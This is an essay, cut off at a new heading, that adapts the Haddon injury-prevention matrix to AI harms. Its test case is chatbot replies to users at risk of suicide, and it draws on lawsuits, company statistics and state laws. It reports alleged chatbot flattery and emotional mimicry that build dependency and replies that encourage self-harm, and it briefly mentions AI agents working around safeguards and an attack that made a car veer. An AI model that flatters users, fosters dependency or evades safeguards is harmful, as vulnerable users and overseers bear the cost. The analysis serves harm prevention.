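# Using the Haddon matrix from injury prevention to organize AI risk mitigation

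## What the Haddon matrix is and where it came from

The Haddon matrix is a table that injury prevention specialists use to sort countermeasures, which are actions meant to prevent harm or make it less severe. The rows are the phases before, during and after the harmful event. The columns are the factors involved in the event: the person who gets hurt, the thing that causes the harm, and the physical and social surroundings. Each cell holds the countermeasures for one phase and one factor. In the version for car crashes, good brakes go in a pre-crash cell, an airbag in a crash cell and an ambulance service in a post-crash cell.

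"Harm reduction" here means reducing the damage from an activity that continues, such as driving. The question is whether a table Haddon designed for car crashes can also organize measures against AI harms.

### William Haddon

William Haddon Jr. (1926–1985) was an American physician with training in public health who spent his early career at New York State's health department. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed two auto-safety laws, one of which ordered the government to write safety standards that carmakers had to meet starting with their 1968 models. TIME's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that week that Johnson had nominated Haddon, then 40, to head the new National Traffic Safety Agency, a forerunner of today's US road-safety regulator. Haddon left government in 1969 to become president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organization. He held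 that post until he died and used it to push for airbags in every new car. According to his obituary in TIME, he called the car industry's resistance a scandal comparable to Watergate.

Haddon published *Accident Research* with Edward Suchman and David Klein in 1964. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) describes it as the first textbook of injury control. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon looked back on the origins of his main ideas.

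### Injury as a transfer of energy

In the first half of the twentieth century, accident research focused mostly on the people who had accidents. *History of Injury Epidemiology*, a University of Pittsburgh lecture by Songer, describes one of the most popular models, H. W. Heinrich's domino theory. In this model, family background gives a person a character flaw such as recklessness, the flaw leads to an unsafe act, the act causes an accident, and the accident causes an injury. Removing any one step prevents those that follow. In principle an engineer could remove any of them, but in practice attention went to the flawed person.

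In 1949, the Harvard epidemiologist John Gordon observed that injuries cluster by season, place and social group, much as infections do. *From monocausality to systems thinking* (2015) recounts one of his comparisons, between a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe and a nightclub fire. Both began with a sharp rise in cases. If injuries behave like infections, something must correspond to the germ, and Gordon proposed objects such as a loose board or a glass-paneled door. Haddon thought this was a mistake, because nobody gets malaria without the malaria parasite, but many people get hurt with no loose board nearby. The counterpart of the germ has to be something without which that kind of damage cannot happen.

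That something is energy. The psychologist James Gibson made the point in 1961, listing its forms as mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. Haddon came to much the same view three months later, apparently on his own: he had sat in on parts of the conference for which Gibson wrote, but had neither heard nor read the paper. On this view a fall, a burn and an electrocution are all one kind of event, in which energy reaches a body in an amount, or at a rate, that the body cannot bear. Energy is the *damaging agent*. (Epidemiologists just say "agent". The longer phrase avoids confusion with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own.)

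The rate at which the body absorbs energy matters as much as the amount. A moving car's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so at 60 miles per hour it carries four times the energy it had at 30. Passengers who lose that energy gradually, through ordinary braking, are unharmed. Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why, published a study in 1942 of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that spreading the force over more time or more of the body reduces the injury. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite a later demonstration by the researcher John Stapp, who rode a rocket sled in a harness and went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about 20 times gravity, with no permanent injury. This suggests that many deaths in ordinary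 crashes result from how the car is built, and Haddon credited De Haven with showing that a substantial majority of the occupants who died would have survived in properly designed cars.

The energy account does not fit every injury neatly. Drowning and poisoning by carbon monoxide or cyanide do not deliver too much energy to anyone, so Haddon explained them as interference with the body's normal exchange of energy. Frostbite comes from a lack of heat, which he called a "negative agent". He also needed a line between injury and disease, since a short, strong dose of a toxic gas causes what doctors call an injury and a weak dose over years causes what they call a disease. He proposed counting damage that appears within 48 hours as injury, though he allowed that one could argue for dropping the time limit altogether. These problems matter little for road crashes, where mechanical energy does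 the damage in under a tenth of a second, but they would matter more if the scheme were applied to harms that build up slowly and involve no energy transfer.

### Host, vehicle and environment

Haddon also took the rest of his vocabulary from infectious disease. The *host* is whoever suffers the harm. The *vehicle* is the object that brings the damaging agent to the host, and a living carrier is called a *vector*. In malaria, the parasite is the agent and the mosquito is the vector. In an electrocution, the vehicle is the power line, and in a crash it is the car. A dog that bites is a vector of mechanical energy. Haddon complained that people in his own field kept confusing the carrier with what it carries, which he thought as hopeless as running a malaria program without distinguishing mosquitoes from parasites. The distinction is useful in practice because an engineer can redesign a car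 but can't eliminate kinetic energy.

The *physical environment* is the setting of the event, such as the road surface, the light and the guardrail. The *social environment* is the laws, norms and institutions around it. For driving, these include drunk-driving laws and friends' attitudes toward drunk driving. Gordon had already split the environment into physical, biological and social parts, as *A life course approach to injury prevention* (2011) points out. Haddon then crossed all these factors with time.

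### The three phases and the table

Baker and Haddon explain the phases with polio. The *pre-event* phase covers whatever affects the chance that a person meets the hazard. Before there was a vaccine, for example, parents kept children away from swimming pools during epidemics. In the *event* phase, the damaging agent acts on the host. The vaccine works in this phase, because the virus may still reach the person but no longer causes paralysis. The *post-event* phase covers salvage, which for polio meant saving the patient's life and restoring as much movement as possible. A countermeasure goes in the row for the phase in which it takes effect, so an airbag belongs to the event phase even though the factory installed it years earlier.

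The older idea of "accident prevention" covered only the pre-event row. It left out measures such as guardrails and airbags, which can save someone whether the driver was drunk, the tire burst or the road was icy. A planner can therefore cut deaths without first determining what causes crashes.

The standard road-crash matrix below is adapted from the one published by SafetyLit, an online index of injury research. It restates each factor as a countermeasure and adds to the sparser cells, mostly with examples from Baker and Haddon.

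| Phase | Host (driver and passengers) | Vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Driver training; staying sober and attentive | Brake and tire maintenance; a clean windshield | Road repair; lighting; wide medians between opposing lanes | Norms against drunk driving and speeding; speed limits |
| Event | Wearing a seat belt; treating conditions that weaken bones | Airbags; a body that absorbs energy; padded dashboards | Guardrails; sign posts that give way; no solid objects beside the road | Enforcement of seat-belt and child-restraint laws; crash-protection standards |
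| Post-event | Good general health; first-aid skills | A fuel tank that resists fire; doors that rescuers can open | Emergency services within reach; clear routes to hospital | Public support for trauma care; training for ambulance crews |

SafetyLit dates the matrix to 1970, though in his own references Haddon traced it to papers from 1968 and 1972. He described it as a family of tables that users could adapt to their purpose, and in 1980 he filled one in for an industrial machine that can catch a worker's hand. Under "vehicle" he put shields over the moving parts (pre-event), an automatic shutoff and alarm for when the machine catches someone (event), and a mechanism for freeing the hand once the machine has stopped (post-event). Under "environment" he put better supervision, alarms that co-workers can set off, and emergency care followed by rehabilitation. A final row recorded the resulting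 damage to people, equipment and surroundings, along with the costs.

Users of the matrix were meant to go through its cells one at a time, looking at where money was already going, what evidence existed and which measures deserved priority given their cost and effect. Haddon called it an aid to judgment and said it offers no formula for what to do in a particular case. An empty cell may mean that nobody has thought about it, or that people have and found nothing that works, and the table doesn't show which.

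### The ten strategies

Haddon came to think that another tool, a list of ten basic strategies for keeping energy from doing damage, was in many respects better than the matrix. He published the list in 1970 as a short note, *On the Escape of Tigers*, in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, and returned to it in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (1973). In 1980 he reworded the strategies in terms of "hazards" in general, so that they would cover lead paint and microbes as well as moving cars. The list below follows the 1980 order, and the examples are his, including a few from the earlier energy version.

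1. Prevent the creation of the hazard: do not produce plutonium, thalidomide or gunpowder.
2. Reduce the amount of it: lower vehicle speeds, put less lead in paint, mine less asbestos.
3. Stop an existing hazard from getting out: pasteurize milk, bolt mine roofs, fit safety catches to guns.
4. Slow the release or spread it out: brakes, shutoff valves, the control rods in a nuclear reactor.
5. Keep the hazard and the host apart in time or space: sidewalks, power lines out of reach, the evacuation of the Bikini Islanders before nuclear tests.
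6. Put a physical barrier between them: surgeons' gloves, childproof caps on poison containers.
7. Change the hazard's basic qualities: roadside poles that break away, crib slats set too close together to strangle a child.
8. Make the host more resistant: immunization, earthquake-resistant buildings, salt for people who work in great heat.
9. Begin to counter damage already done: rescue the shipwrecked, reattach a severed limb, dig out trapped miners.
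10. Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate: physical therapy, cosmetic surgery after an injury, rebuilding after a fire.

The sequence follows the hazard from its origin to the host and on to recovery, so it roughly parallels the rows of the matrix but does not match them cell for cell. Runyan and Baker think the first strategy is valuable because it makes people ask whether a dangerous product has to exist at all, and they mention all-terrain vehicles, certain handguns and cigarettes. That strategy is mostly unavailable for an activity society intends to keep, such as driving, so prevention depends mostly on the other nine.

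In the 1980 version, Haddon claimed that the ten strategies cover every measure anyone could take to protect any living thing, structure or system from any environmental hazard, including oil spills, weapons and governments that wage war. This may well be true, but partly because the categories are so broad. It is hard to think of a protective measure that would not count as separation, a barrier or added resistance, so the list does not help anyone choose which measure to try. A more useful feature is that the strategies can be used without full knowledge of causes. Pasteurization, for example, protects people who drink milk even when nobody knows which germ was in it.

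### Passive and active measures

In the early 1960s Haddon also began sorting countermeasures by how much they demand of the person at risk. A *passive* measure protects people without any action on their part, while an *active* measure requires them to do something, usually every time. Airbags and purified city water are passive, while manual seat belts and advice to boil water at home are active. He meant these as the two ends of a scale, and he held that public-health agencies had consistently got better results from more passive measures.

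His followers mostly agree, because of how people behave. The National Academies' *Prevention of Injury* (1985) ranked three approaches from generally least to most effective: persuading people to act safely, requiring it by law, and protecting them automatically. Fewer people take a precaution if it requires more effort or has to be repeated more often, and the people at highest risk tend to be the hardest to reach. About half of motorcyclists wear helmets where no law requires it and nearly all do where one exists, but teenagers and drunk drivers are less likely than other people to wear seat belts even when the law requires them. The report also applies the ranking to poisoning in children. Selling a medicine in containers too small to hold a toxic dose works best, because no one has to remember anything. Childproof caps come next, and advice to lock the cabinet comes last.

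Seat belts gave the early researchers their best evidence. Baker and Haddon describe an experiment in a community with two television cables, where viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages in favor of belts. Belt use did not rise. A national version of the campaign would have cost about seven million dollars. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 cars made no substantial difference either, since most people found ways around them. In 1974 manufacturers introduced systems that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had worked their belts. About half of drivers in those cars wore belts, against a quarter in other cars, though the comparison is rough because people who buy new cars may differ from other drivers. Passive protection that comes only in new cars also takes many years to reach most people, because new models are a small share of the cars on the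 road.

Haddon's argument was about responsibility as well as effectiveness. He believed that carmakers emphasized drivers' duties to draw attention away from their own, and that blaming victims had delayed better crash protection for years.

Songer describes a core of practitioners who think only passive measures are worth considering. He finds this short-sighted because passive protection is not always practical, active measures are often cheaper, and newer evidence favors combining the two. The line between passive and active measures is also not always clear. Songer counts child safety caps as passive, but the National Academies committee noted that adults sometimes leave them off. The committee also credited a school education program, an active measure, with reducing pedestrian injuries among children. Haddon himself accepted measures aimed at individuals, so long as they were judged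 like any other measure, by how much they reduced the total damage.

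## Defining the event and the columns for an AI harm

A planner has to decide what counts as the event and what each column stands for before filling in a matrix. Both decisions are easy for a car crash but not for harms that involve AI. Apart from work on automated cars, nobody seems to have published a Haddon matrix for AI, so any choice of event and columns is a proposal that needs testing. A good test case is a chatbot's conversations with a user who is at risk of suicide. Court filings and company figures document this case fairly well, and the chatbot's part in it involves no transfer of energy, which should make Haddon's scheme hard to apply.

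### The chatbot case

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters, over the death of her son. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025, and seven more suits followed that November, four of them over suicides. By December 1, 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), though not all of them concern a death.

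Most of these plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, a rule that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The families argue that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service and that product liability law doesn't apply to it.

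Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI too, on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The main accusation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that some of its models flatter users and mimic human emotion in ways that build dependency.

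OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) calculated that the first figure represents over a million people a week.

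That number is less reliable than it looks, as OpenAI warned. If 15 users in every 10,000 are at risk, a detection system that finds 12 of them and wrongly flags one in 200 of the other users will flag about 62 people, and about 50 of those will be false alarms. A small change in the error rate changes the estimate a lot. The figure counts people who showed signs of risk for any reason. It doesn't count harmful replies or suicide attempts, and it isn't evidence that the chatbot raised or lowered anyone's risk.

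### Fixing the event

A harm is usually the end of a sequence, and the event could be almost any point in it. In a house fire, it might be the moment someone drops a cigarette into a wastebasket, the sofa catches, or a child passes out from carbon monoxide. The choice is arbitrary, but it determines what counts as before and after. A sprinkler is a post-event measure if the event is the dropped cigarette and a pre-event measure if the event is the child passing out.

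The choice of event determines each measure's row, because a measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect. If the event is the fire, a smoke detector is an event-phase measure because it goes off when smoke fills the room. A cigarette that goes out by itself before it can light the upholstery is a pre-event measure.

Users of the matrix can check where they have placed an idea by filling in the sentence "[idea] changes [factor] and takes effect in the [phase] phase." For a chatbot, one completed version would be "a filter that blocks harmful replies changes the app and takes effect in the event phase." The exercise is most useful when the sentence is hard to complete, as with safety testing before release. Testing protects users only through the changes engineers make as a result, and those changes take effect when the chatbot replies to someone.

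In the chatbot case, the event could plausibly be the first message in which the user shows signs of risk, a harmful reply from the chatbot, or the suicide attempt. The table below places seven measures under each event only to show the effect of the choice. It is not a list of what works.

| Measure | Event = first message showing risk | Event = harmful reply | Event = attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
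| Age limit at sign-up | Pre-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Detecting signs of risk in a message | Event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Training the model to reply safely | Post-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Filter that stops a harmful reply before the user sees it | Post-event | Event | Pre-event |
| Parent who acts on an alert | Post-event | Post-event | Pre-event |
| Keeping the means of suicide out of reach | Post-event | Post-event | Event |
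| Emergency medical care | Post-event | Post-event | Post-event |

Five of the seven change rows. The attempt is an appealing choice of event because it is what everyone wants to prevent, and hospitals and coroners keep records of it. This choice also covers people at risk whose chatbot gave good replies. But it puts almost everything an AI company can do in the pre-event row, so the matrix no longer separates a model that doesn't write a harmful reply from a filter that catches one. In traffic safety, the same distinction is between crash avoidance, which prevents a crash, and crashworthiness, which protects people during one.

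Choosing the first message as the event has the opposite problem. Nearly every measure becomes post-event, leaving little in the pre-event row beyond keeping people at risk away from chatbots or relieving their distress in some other way. This choice also treats the disclosure as the harm, when disclosing distress, even to a chatbot, may be how a person starts to get help.

Defining the event as the harmful reply spreads the measures most evenly. The harmful reply is also the closest match to the crash, because it is when the thing that does the damage reaches the host. These two reasons make it the best of the three for planning what an AI company should do. A hospital or a school could reasonably choose the attempt instead, and would get a different table.

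The event is better defined as a stretch of conversation, perhaps over several chats, than as a single reply. In that stretch, the chatbot's replies to a user at risk encourage self-harm, make it easier, or pass over clear signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. Length matters too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations, and that its filters had sometimes let content through because they underestimated its severity.

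Because an event like this can happen again, to the same user or another, one measure can belong in both the post-event and pre-event rows. A court that sends a drunk driver to treatment after a crash is responding to that crash and also trying to prevent the next one. Likewise, when a company corrects its model after a bad conversation, the correction is post-event for the person in that conversation and pre-event for everyone who uses the chatbot afterward.

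Timing also decides whether a measure has any effect. An alert to a parent works only if the parent acts on it. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on ChatGPT alerts that did not reach parents in tests. Human review has a similar weakness. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI has too few reviewers to read all the disturbing messages they are supposed to. A planner who counts that review as an event-phase measure because the company intended it as one will overstate how well users are protected.

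### Why before and after deployment is a different division

Lists of AI risks often use a different division by time, separating risks that arise before a system is deployed (released for use) from those that arise after. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications. Of these, 13% were described as occurring before deployment and 62% after it, and the timing of the rest was unclear.

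Haddon's pre-event phase is not the same as the period before deployment, because his phases are defined around an event that happens to a host, not around a product's release date. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, such an event may happen many times a day, and its pre-event, event and post-event phases all come after deployment. A harm during testing can instead run through all three phases before any release. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

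The mix-up leads to bad planning. A company that sorts its measures by date will put safety training, red-teaming (paying people to attack the system to find its weaknesses) and building filters together under "before deployment". If it then reads that heading as "pre-event", the prevention row looks full and the event row looks empty, although filters protect during the event. Deployment also isn't a single date, since companies keep updating models after release. The repository isn't at fault, because its purpose is to sort risks, and a developer deciding what to check before a launch needs the launch date more than Haddon's phases.

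### What plays the part of energy

The columns are harder to define, because Haddon's scheme depends on separating the car from the energy it carries. Haddon required a damaging agent to be something without which that kind of damage can't happen, and an AI equivalent should meet the same test. The agent also has to reach the host, and if it resembles energy, more of it should do more damage. Three candidates for the agent are the system's capability (what it is able to do), its permissions (what its operators let it do) and the content it sends to a person.

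*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways AI leads to harm, based on cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection drawn mostly from news reports. The first two columns below follow Hoffmann's definitions and examples. The last column answers the question about the damaging agent for each example.

| Mechanism | Example | What reached the person harmed |
|---|---|---|
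| Harm by design: the developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent | Often nothing directly; the images reach other people |
| Misuse: a user turns the system to harm against the developer's intention | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing | A deceptive message, sent by the hacker |
| Attack on an AI system | Researchers found they could make a Tesla veer toward oncoming traffic (an experiment) | On a real road, the energy of the crash |
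| AI failure: error, malfunction or bias | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a program | A decision to cut care |
| Failure of human oversight | UK officials canceled visas after reviewers accepted the results of flawed voice-recognition software | A canceled visa |
| Integration harm: a working system in the wrong setting | Starbucks software that gave workers erratic shifts | A schedule |

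Capability explains these cases poorly. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to model capability, because many of the incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. The Arkansas algorithm just worked from a questionnaire. In a random sample of 200 incidents, the most common mechanism was plain AI failure, which accounted for 89. Hoffmann's conclusion is a judgment from cases, however, not a measured correlation between capability and harm. The news also covers some kinds of incident far more than others, and past incidents are a poor guide to rare disasters that only very capable systems could cause.

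The chatbot case supports the same conclusion. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare answers in 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that its newer GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. The improvement presumably came from training the model for that purpose. Kinetic energy is different, because adding speed can't make a car safer. Capability is more like the size of the engine, a property of the vehicle that affects how much harm is possible but never itself reaches the host.

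Capability matters more for misuse. Limiting a model's capability would help keep criminals from using it to write working malware, but some misuse needs very little capability. Hoffmann describes forum users who used a commercial voice-cloning tool to make fake celebrity voices say hateful things.

Permissions fit the chatbot case less well. A chatbot with no access to files, bank accounts or the web can still produce a harmful reply, since the only permission it needs is to talk to the user. One could count that as a permission, or count the memory it keeps between chats, but then the word covers nearly everything. Permissions seem much more important for AI agents, where a system without the right credentials may be unable to do damage. Even so, they work like a valve, controlling how much gets through while something else does the damage.

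Content fits the chatbot case best as the agent. Without its replies the chatbot would cause no harm, and the chatbot is the vehicle that carries them to the host. Treating content as the agent also accounts for the host's own condition. Most people could read the same reply without injury, just as most passengers would be unhurt by a jolt that breaks the bones of someone with osteoporosis.

The fit is still loose because harmful content has no unit of measurement, whereas an engineer can measure a moving car's energy in joules without knowing who is inside. People have to judge whether content is harmful, but when OpenAI's clinicians rated whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Without an independent measure, "harmful content" can come to mean "whatever came before the harm", which explains nothing. Some alleged harms also involve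 an omission, such as a chatbot carrying on as normal when it should have pointed to a crisis line. Haddon's "negative agent", his label for the missing heat in frostbite, could be stretched to cover omissions, but it is awkward in both cases.

Misuse by a third person also raises the question of whom the content has to reach. In phishing, that is clearly the victim. The chatbot writes the message and the hacker sends it, so the hacker is a vector in Haddon's terms. The harm lies partly in how the message is used, since its wording may be identical to that of an honest business email. Hoffmann points out that a safeguard strict enough to stop phishing emails would probably stop other emails too, because a model lacks the context to determine the user's intent.

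A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Whatever the court decides, bullets injured the victims, so the damaging agent was mechanical energy, as in any shooting. The case therefore belongs in an ordinary matrix for gun violence, with the chatbot as one possible influence in the pre-event row. Using a matrix for harmful content would hide the measures most likely to save a victim, such as locked doors and fast treatment of bleeding.

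Together these cases suggest defining the damaging agent in an AI harm more broadly than content, as the system's *output* at the point where it reaches the host or changes something the host depends on. An output can be a message, a decision about someone's care or a command that deletes files. In the chatbot case the output is the reply, so "content" is enough there. Like Haddon's ten strategies, the broader definition includes so much that it gives little guidance about what to do first.

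The planner can do all of this without settling which of Hoffmann's mechanisms the chatbot case belongs to, because a filter that stops the reply protects the user under any of them. If a reply broke OpenAI's rules, the harm looks like an AI failure. If the chatbot worked as intended but was the wrong thing for a distressed teenager to rely on, it looks like integration harm. The families say that OpenAI deliberately chose intimacy over safety, which moves the case toward harm by design, although Hoffmann reserves that label for systems whose developers intend the harm and treats doubtful cases as unintentional. Courts need to settle the mechanism to assign fault.

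### An exposure that changes

Even if we treat the reply as the damaging agent, AI still differs from other hazards. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) argue that public health should study AI as an *exposure*, meaning something people come into contact with that may affect their health, such as tobacco smoke. They find no other exposure with the same combination of properties. They say AI generates new content, adapts to each person in real time, acts on several influences on health at once (the information people find, their habits, their relationships), and changes with updates in ways users cannot see.

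What a user writes to a chatbot shapes its next reply, so two teenagers who each spend an hour a day on the same app may have had quite different exposures. Parikh and colleagues note that this breaks a standard assumption of health studies, that people recorded as receiving the same treatment received the same thing. The energy in a car crash is simpler to define, because a crash at 30 miles per hour involves the same physics whoever is in the car and whatever they said beforehand.

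Updates cause a similar problem over time. In one of OpenAI's automated tests, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time and the previous version 77% of the time. Both versions carried the same name. A researcher who followed ChatGPT users through that autumn would have studied two exposures and might have reported them as one. So an entry in the vehicle column of an AI matrix needs a version and a date, much as a crash-test rating applies to a particular model year. (AI agents that work around safeguards on purpose are a harder case.)

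Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would follow, for 12 months, adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression. It would record their chatbot use through surveys and app logs and count new cases of depression. Teenagers who are already becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of whatever the teenager gave up to use it. The study is only a design so far. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes, so population data cannot yet show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

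They also borrow a useful distinction from air pollution research, between the pollution in a city's air and the amount a given resident breathes in. *Personal* exposure to AI is direct use by choice, such as asking a chatbot for advice. *Ambient* exposure comes from AI in the institutions and media around a person, whether or not that person uses it. For example, a patient who has never opened ChatGPT is exposed to AI if the hospital uses an algorithm to decide who waits longest in the emergency room. They acknowledge that the two kinds can overlap, as when someone chooses to scroll through health posts that an algorithm selected.

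In the matrix, personal exposure falls mostly in the vehicle column and ambient exposure in the environment columns. The chatbot case is largely personal. Parikh and colleagues match ambient exposure with regulation and personal exposure with behavior and education, but the injury record gives reason to disagree. Driving is also a personal choice, and Haddon spent his career arguing that designing a safer car does more than instructing the driver. Similarly, teenagers' choice to open a chatbot is no reason to rely mainly on teaching them to use it well. Parikh and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also mention redesigning the platforms.

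### Columns from automated cars

Researchers have rebuilt the matrix for a system with AI in it in only one area, automated cars. Engineers grade these cars by level. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere a skilled person could drive.

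For Level 3, injury-prevention researchers kept Haddon's columns and divided each into a conventional and an autonomous part. For Levels 4 and 5, researchers in the same line of work used six columns. They renamed the "driver" column "human" because nobody is driving, though people still install updates, decide when to switch the system on, and can misuse it. They split the vehicle into software and hardware, and the physical environment into the road and the communications network that cars use to exchange messages with each other and with traffic lights. The social environment remained a single column.

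They also gave up the idea that each column has separate duties. In a Level 4 car, the software, the network and the person may all help avoid the same collision. The researchers therefore combined the matrix with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which protective measures are slices of cheese with holes in them, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. In the combined model, each measure that someone fails to take is a hole, and a measure in another column may cover it. This is still a proposal, and no trial has tested whether engineers who use it build safer cars.

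The columns are linked because designers of one part make assumptions about the others. The researchers give the example of anti-lock brakes. One comparison found that cars with these brakes were 24% more likely to be in a crash that killed one of their own occupants than the same models without them. The researchers explain that some drivers were not used to how the brakes behaved, while others trusted them and drove in worse conditions. The engineers had based an improvement to the vehicle on an assumption about the host, in this case the driver. Designers who test a chatbot's safeguards mainly on short exchanges make a similar assumption, which doesn't hold for a user who talks to it for hours.

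The vehicle column is also worth splitting for the chatbot case, but differently. Hardware hardly matters, since the same harmful reply can arrive on a phone or a laptop. The useful split is between the *model*, the trained system that writes the replies, and the *app* around it, which includes filters, memory, age checks and alerts. Different teams often look after the two, and sometimes different companies do, as when an insurer builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model. This split gives the following columns.

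| Column | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|
| Host | The user at risk of suicide |
| Vehicle: model | The trained system that writes the replies, with its version and date |
| Vehicle: app | Filters, memory, age checks, alerts and account settings |
| Physical and digital environment | Where the user is, who is nearby, how close help is, and which other sites and apps are in reach |
| Social environment | Family and friends, school, the law, and the company's policies and commercial incentives |

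The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service doesn't affect the vehicle columns, because the chatbot carries the reply to the user either way. The dispute belongs in the social environment column, because the answer will affect how much legal pressure the company faces to make changes in the other columns.

Overlapping duties can also leave a gap. Hoffmann reports that US regulators investigating crashes of cars with driver-assistance technology found many in which the system had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The vehicle and the driver were both supposed to cover that moment, but in practice neither did. Parent alerts have the same weakness, since they pass the duty from the app to the family. A planner who lists an alert in the app column should also check that the social environment column includes a parent who will see it in time and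 know what to do.

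## Finding countermeasures for each cell

Once the event and the columns are settled, the planner can start filling cells. In the test case, the event is a stretch of harmful replies to a user at risk of suicide. Going through Haddon's ten strategies in order helps the planner get past the first ideas that come to mind, which for chatbots are usually a filter and a hotline number. Nobody seems to have published this mapping, so where each measure belongs is open to argument.

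Many of the candidate countermeasures now appear in US state laws on *companion chatbots*. California's definition covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, however the company markets them. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) therefore expects the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws in September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force.

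California has two such laws. SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, Adam's Law, on September 10. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its duties start on July 1, 2027, so nobody can yet know how well they work.

### The product and its replies

Strategy 1, preventing the creation of the hazard, raises the question of whether the product has to exist, which Runyan and Baker ask about all-terrain vehicles. For chatbots, the practical question is whether companies should offer companion bots to children. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would keep everyone under 18 off them. Among state laws, Connecticut's comes closest to such a ban. It forbids offering a companion bot to a minor if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, regardless of the company's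 efforts to prevent them. Tobey and colleagues say the law takes effect in 2027, while Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives October 1, 2026.

The second strategy is to reduce the amount of the hazard. Under Adam's Law, a child gets two hours of chatbot use a day and no push notifications unless a parent changes the settings. Time stands in for the amount of harmful content, which has no unit of measurement. The limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app.

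Training the model to reply safely fits strategy 3, stopping an existing hazard from getting out. It works like the safety catch on a gun, because the model may still be able to write the harmful reply. This measure is in use and has the best numbers, from the two tests in which OpenAI's newer models outperformed its older ones. But OpenAI ran both tests on its own products, and neither measured what happened to users. SB 243 already requires companies to have a protocol for preventing self-harm content, whatever the user's age. Many of the newer rules ask for "reasonable measures". Colorado's attorney general has proposed judging these partly by how effective the available safeguards are and how well the company tests and monitors them.

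Strategy 4, slowing the release or spreading it out, could mean limiting continuous use. SB 243 requires a reminder to take a break every three hours when the company knows the user is a minor. Adam's Law replaces this with a default limit of one hour per session and turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. Companies may leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening the safeguards. These limits make sense if safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

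The bluntest version of strategy 4 is to end the conversation. This could easily backfire, since a teenager who has just described a plan to die would be left alone. Steering the teenager toward a person who can help seems better. The one-hour limit has a similar problem. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), makes no exception for a child who is disclosing distress when the hour runs out, although the company must still refer that child to a crisis service.

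### Between the chatbot and the user

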